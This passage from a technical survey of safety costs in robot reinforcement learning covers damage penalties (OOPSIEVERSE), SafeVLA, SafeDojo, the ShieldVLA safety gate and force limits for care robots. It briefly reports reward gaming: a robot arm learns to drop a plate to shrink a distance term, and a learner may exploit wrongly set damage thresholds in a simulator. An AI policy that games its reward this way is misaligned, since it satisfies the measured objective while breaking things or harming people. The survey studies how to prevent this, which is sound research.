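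The simulation may exaggerate the force. To keep the simulation fast, Assistax uses only rigid bodies, which do not give way as flesh does, so a brief knock can produce an unrealistically high peak. But even a hundredth of that peak would be ten times the target force.

### Why video judges miss force

The image model judged some of the policies from 20 evenly spaced frames of each attempt. In a 1,000-step episode, that is one frame every 50 steps, so the frames will usually miss a brief hard press. Even a frame taken during the press would show only the tool touching the arm. When the simulated skin cannot dent, a force of 3 newtons looks much the same as one of 3,000.

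People also find contact hard to judge from video. Two of the paper's authors rated how fully the robot had completed its task in 257 clips, without knowing which method had produced each clip. The rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores (1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders) was 0.78 on simple tabletop tasks but only 0.36 on the care tasks. The care figure comes from 70 clips and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.76.

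The raters gave the care clips an average score of 0.45 out of 1, while the benchmark's average was 0.24. The raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. The weak correlation is therefore evidence that contact is hard to see, and only indirect evidence about excessive force.

On low-scoring policies, the image model matched the benchmark about as well as people did. On high-scoring ones, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving such models the measurements a task depends on, such as speed. For a care robot, these would include contact force.

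### Subtracting damage from the reward

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds damage estimates to two existing household simulators. The robot and each object start with a health of 100 and lose health when they suffer mechanical, thermal or fluid damage.

For mechanical damage, the program splits the contact forces on an object into two parts. One part, $F_\parallel$, acts along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in an impact. The rest, $F_\perp$, is typical of squeezing or steady pressure. The damage in one step is

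$$d_{\text{mech}}=\Lambda\max(\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-E,\ 0),$$

where $E$ is the load that the object tolerates, $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage grows beyond it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two kinds of force. For a wineglass, $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.5, $E$ is 15 and $\Lambda$ is 100. If forces are in newtons, a knock of 15 newtons does no damage and one of 16 destroys the glass. A plate tolerates 50 newtons and loses all its health at 60.

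Thermal damage starts when an object's temperature leaves a permitted range, and fluid damage when too many simulated liquid particles touch it. A laptop, for example, tolerates 20 particles. The robot's reward is then

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-w\,(d_{\text{mech}}+d_{\text{therm}}+d_{\text{fluid}}).$$

The force penalty for the catheter had a similar form but used a single threshold for every artery, whereas here each object can have its own threshold.

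### Safe completion and plain completion

Balaji and colleagues count an attempt as a safe completion if the robot finishes the task and every object keeps more than 95 points of health. Plain completion ignores damage. They tested the damage penalty on three simulated tasks.

| Task | Training with the penalty | Safe completion without → with penalty | Plain completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | From scratch | Almost 0% → over 80% | Over 80% with the penalty, no figure without it |
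| Shelving a cereal box | Steering a pretrained policy | 13% → 33% | Roughly unchanged during training, no exact figure |
| Moving a cup of water | Fine-tuning a pretrained policy | 20% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

In the plate task, the arm starts with the plate in its gripper and loses points at each step according to the plate's distance from the target. With this reward alone, it learned to drop the plate, which reduced the distance quickly. As in the room with the vase, a term meant to guide the robot encouraged it to break something. With the damage penalty added, the arm put the plate down gently. The distance term probably also helped the penalty work, because an arm that held the plate still would have kept losing points.

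The water-moving task shows most clearly that a safety term does not have to reduce task success. The pretrained policy already finished every attempt but usually caused damage. After fine-tuning, it finished every attempt safely. This was an easy case, since the arm only had to choose where to move a cup it was already holding.

The cereal-box policy turns random noise into a movement, and training changed only how the robot chose the noise. The robot could therefore select only movements the policy could already produce, which may explain why safe completion stopped at 33%.

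The plate experiment compared training with and without the penalty. The other two experiments compared the fine-tuned policy with the policy before fine-tuning, so some of their gains could have come from extra training. The cereal-box results make this less likely, because damage fell during training while plain completion stayed about the same.

Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a pretrained model from Nvidia, without further training. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so safely in only 4%. It lit a piece of wood in 60% of attempts, but never safely.

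### Fine-tuning pretrained models under a safety cost

GR00T is a vision-language-action model, like the pretrained policies that researchers fine-tuned on success alone. Li, Yin and colleagues explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) that developers train the parts of such a model that process images and language on internet data before the model learns to imitate robot demonstrations. Imitation training scores the model only on how closely it matches the recorded actions, so copying a careless demonstration scores as well as copying a careful one.

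SafeVLA (distinct from SafeVLA-Bench) is a training method that Borong Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It adds a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety cost. The model attempts tasks in simulated homes and receives a reward for progress and a cost for unsafe events, such as those involving fragile objects or dangerous equipment. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on the cost during training.

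*SafeDojo* (2026) retested SafeVLA on a simulated arm that had to work around obstacles, and reported both overall success and success without a collision. All the policies started from the same model, which had been trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. They were then trained with obstacles near the target object. The unfamiliar test layout placed the obstacles further from the target but in the arm's path.

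| Method | Plain success, training layout | Safe success, training layout | Plain success, new layout | Safe success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| Task reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

Compared with training on the task reward alone, SafeVLA raised safe success by 5 or 6 percentage points without lowering plain success on average. On the longest tasks in the training layout, however, plain success fell from 49% to 38% and safe success did not improve.

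The method in the bottom row trains the arm inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each movement. One network estimates task success from the predicted images, and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle. The safety cost is the average over the 16 riskiest steps, so a short collision still raises it clearly even among hundreds of harmless steps.

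This method also uses a Lagrange multiplier, and the results depended heavily on its starting value. On one task, a starting weight of 0.2 led to 74% plain and 58% safe success, compared with 36% and 26% for a weight of 0.6. In principle the multiplier should adjust to the right weight during training, but training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, probably too few to correct a poor starting value.

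Removing the safety constraint also lowered plain success. The researchers attribute the drop to collisions blocking the arm, loosening its grip and knocking the target object out of place. When collisions make the task harder, a robot loses little by avoiding them.

### Averaged costs and a safety gate

*VLSA* (2025) argues that training of this kind makes safety a soft objective and puts no explicit limit on what the robot does in operation. It proposes AEGIS, a filter that corrects unsafe actions before the robot takes them. In the retest above, 88% of AEGIS's successes in the training layout were safe, compared with 83% of SafeVLA's. But the filter made the arm fail so often that there were fewer safe successes than with the same model unfiltered.

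Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, make a related criticism. A limit on the average cost leaves some violations, they argue, and a penalty that applies everywhere can make the robot too cautious even where there is no danger. Their method instead estimates the worst moment that lies ahead. If $\ell(s_t)$ is the safety margin at step $t$, positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation, the value of a state is

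$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\ell(s_t).$$

Without discounting, a route with margins of 0.5, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5 has a value of −0.1, its lowest margin. A state has a negative value if even the safest policy would eventually cause a violation. The remaining states form a set close to the viability kernel that Massiani and colleagues used to decide how large a penalty should be.

A network learns to estimate this value for each action, and the estimate acts as a gate during training. The algorithm adjusts the policy only to earn more task reward when the estimate is above a threshold, and only to make it safer when the estimate is below. The gate is not needed after training.

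The margins come from an image model that rates each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The researchers weight the answers and calibrate the total against one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened.

Tayal and Nambi compared the two methods on five simulated tasks. They counted an attempt as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a violation, and did not report how often it reached the goal regardless of violations.

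| Task | Safe success, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA | Safety cost per episode, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding obstacles | 22% → 32% | 2.66 → 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot finding a ball | 34% → 54% | 14.6 → 6.9 |
| Home robot reaching a place | 59% → 68% | 1.82 → 1.44 |
| Home robot fetching an object | 34% → 49% | 8.98 → 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% → 45% | 13.4 → 3.5 |

Safe success rose by 13 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract reports a 57% drop in safety cost, but the average drop across the five tasks in the table is about 47%. Even with the new method, robots failed to complete a third to two thirds of attempts safely.

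In a further test on the ball-finding task, the researchers kept the new safety estimate but used it as an ordinary penalty. The cost was 7.8 and safe success was 33%. The gate therefore accounted for essentially all of the gain in success but less than half of the reduction in cost. This fits the criticism that a penalty applied everywhere makes a robot too cautious, though the evidence comes from one task.

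The gate's threshold, which acts as a safety margin, also needs tuning. On the car task, raising it from 0 to 0.05 reduced the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and raised success from 42% to 46%. Raising it further to 0.15 almost eliminated the cost but lowered success to 41%.

The image model is probably the weakest part of the method. The researchers tested it on difficult frames from just before a collision in the ball-finding task. Given one safe and one unsafe frame, it rated the unsafe one as more dangerous only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

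### Who decides what counts as damage

Each of these safety signals depends on its designers' choices. Balaji and colleagues set the fragility of each object by hand. Their list gives both a beer bottle and a wineglass a tolerance of 15 newtons, and a wine bottle 50. Users can change these values, but the list covers only objects and the robot, so an arm could hurt a person without losing any reward. Tayal and Nambi chose the weights for their image model's answers, giving contact with an obstacle 5 points and a blocked view 2.

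For a care robot, the acceptable force also depends on the patient. Hinckeldey and colleagues gave their simulated patients different preferences, although they still chose the possible ranges, which ended at 5 newtons. They trained robots with five patients and tested them with 625 others. The robots did noticeably worse with the new patients, almost entirely because they adapted poorly to new preferences. Hinckeldey and colleagues had picked the five to make the test hard, and the gap shrank considerably when the training group was larger or more representative.

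A designer could set separate force limits for pain and comfort. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, already lists limits for physical contact, and the BIRD researchers used it to judge the 3,000-newton press. The designer could base the maximum force on such a document and let the patient choose a comfortable force below it.

### Errors in the damage signal on real objects

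A simulated damage threshold can be too high or too low. If a real wine bottle cracks at 40 newtons but the simulator tolerates 50, the damage penalty gives the robot no reason to prefer a push of 35 newtons to one of 45, so it may learn to push hard enough to break real bottles. If the threshold is too low, the robot may avoid contact that the task requires. Shelving the cereal box, for example, meant pushing against a paper bag to keep away from the bottles and glass.

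Balaji and colleagues tested how well their damage estimates carried over to a real Franka arm, on the cereal-box task and on pouring water near a laptop. They trained one policy to imitate demonstrations recorded without damage feedback. They trained another on a larger set of demonstrations, after removing every episode in which an object lost more than 5 points of health. Each policy made 20 attempts.

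| Demonstrations | Plain completion | Safe completion | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without damage feedback | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Filtered by simulated damage | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The drop in unsafe behaviour is statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.001) and suggests that rough damage estimates can separate careful demonstrations from careless ones. But both policies learned by imitation, and accurate estimates matter more when damage is a penalty in reinforcement learning. A learner that searches for the highest reward may find movements that the simulator wrongly treats as harmless, whereas an imitating robot mostly stays close to what people did.

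*SafeDojo* trained a policy with reinforcement learning inside the video model and tested it on a real Franka arm. Over five tasks, the policy averaged 76% plain success and 70% safe success, the best of the methods tested, though from a modest number of trials. *SafeDojo*'s safety labels record only whether the arm hit an obstacle, not how hard. That is enough when the arm should never touch the obstacles, but an arm that scratches an itch has to touch the patient, so its reward needs a measure of force.
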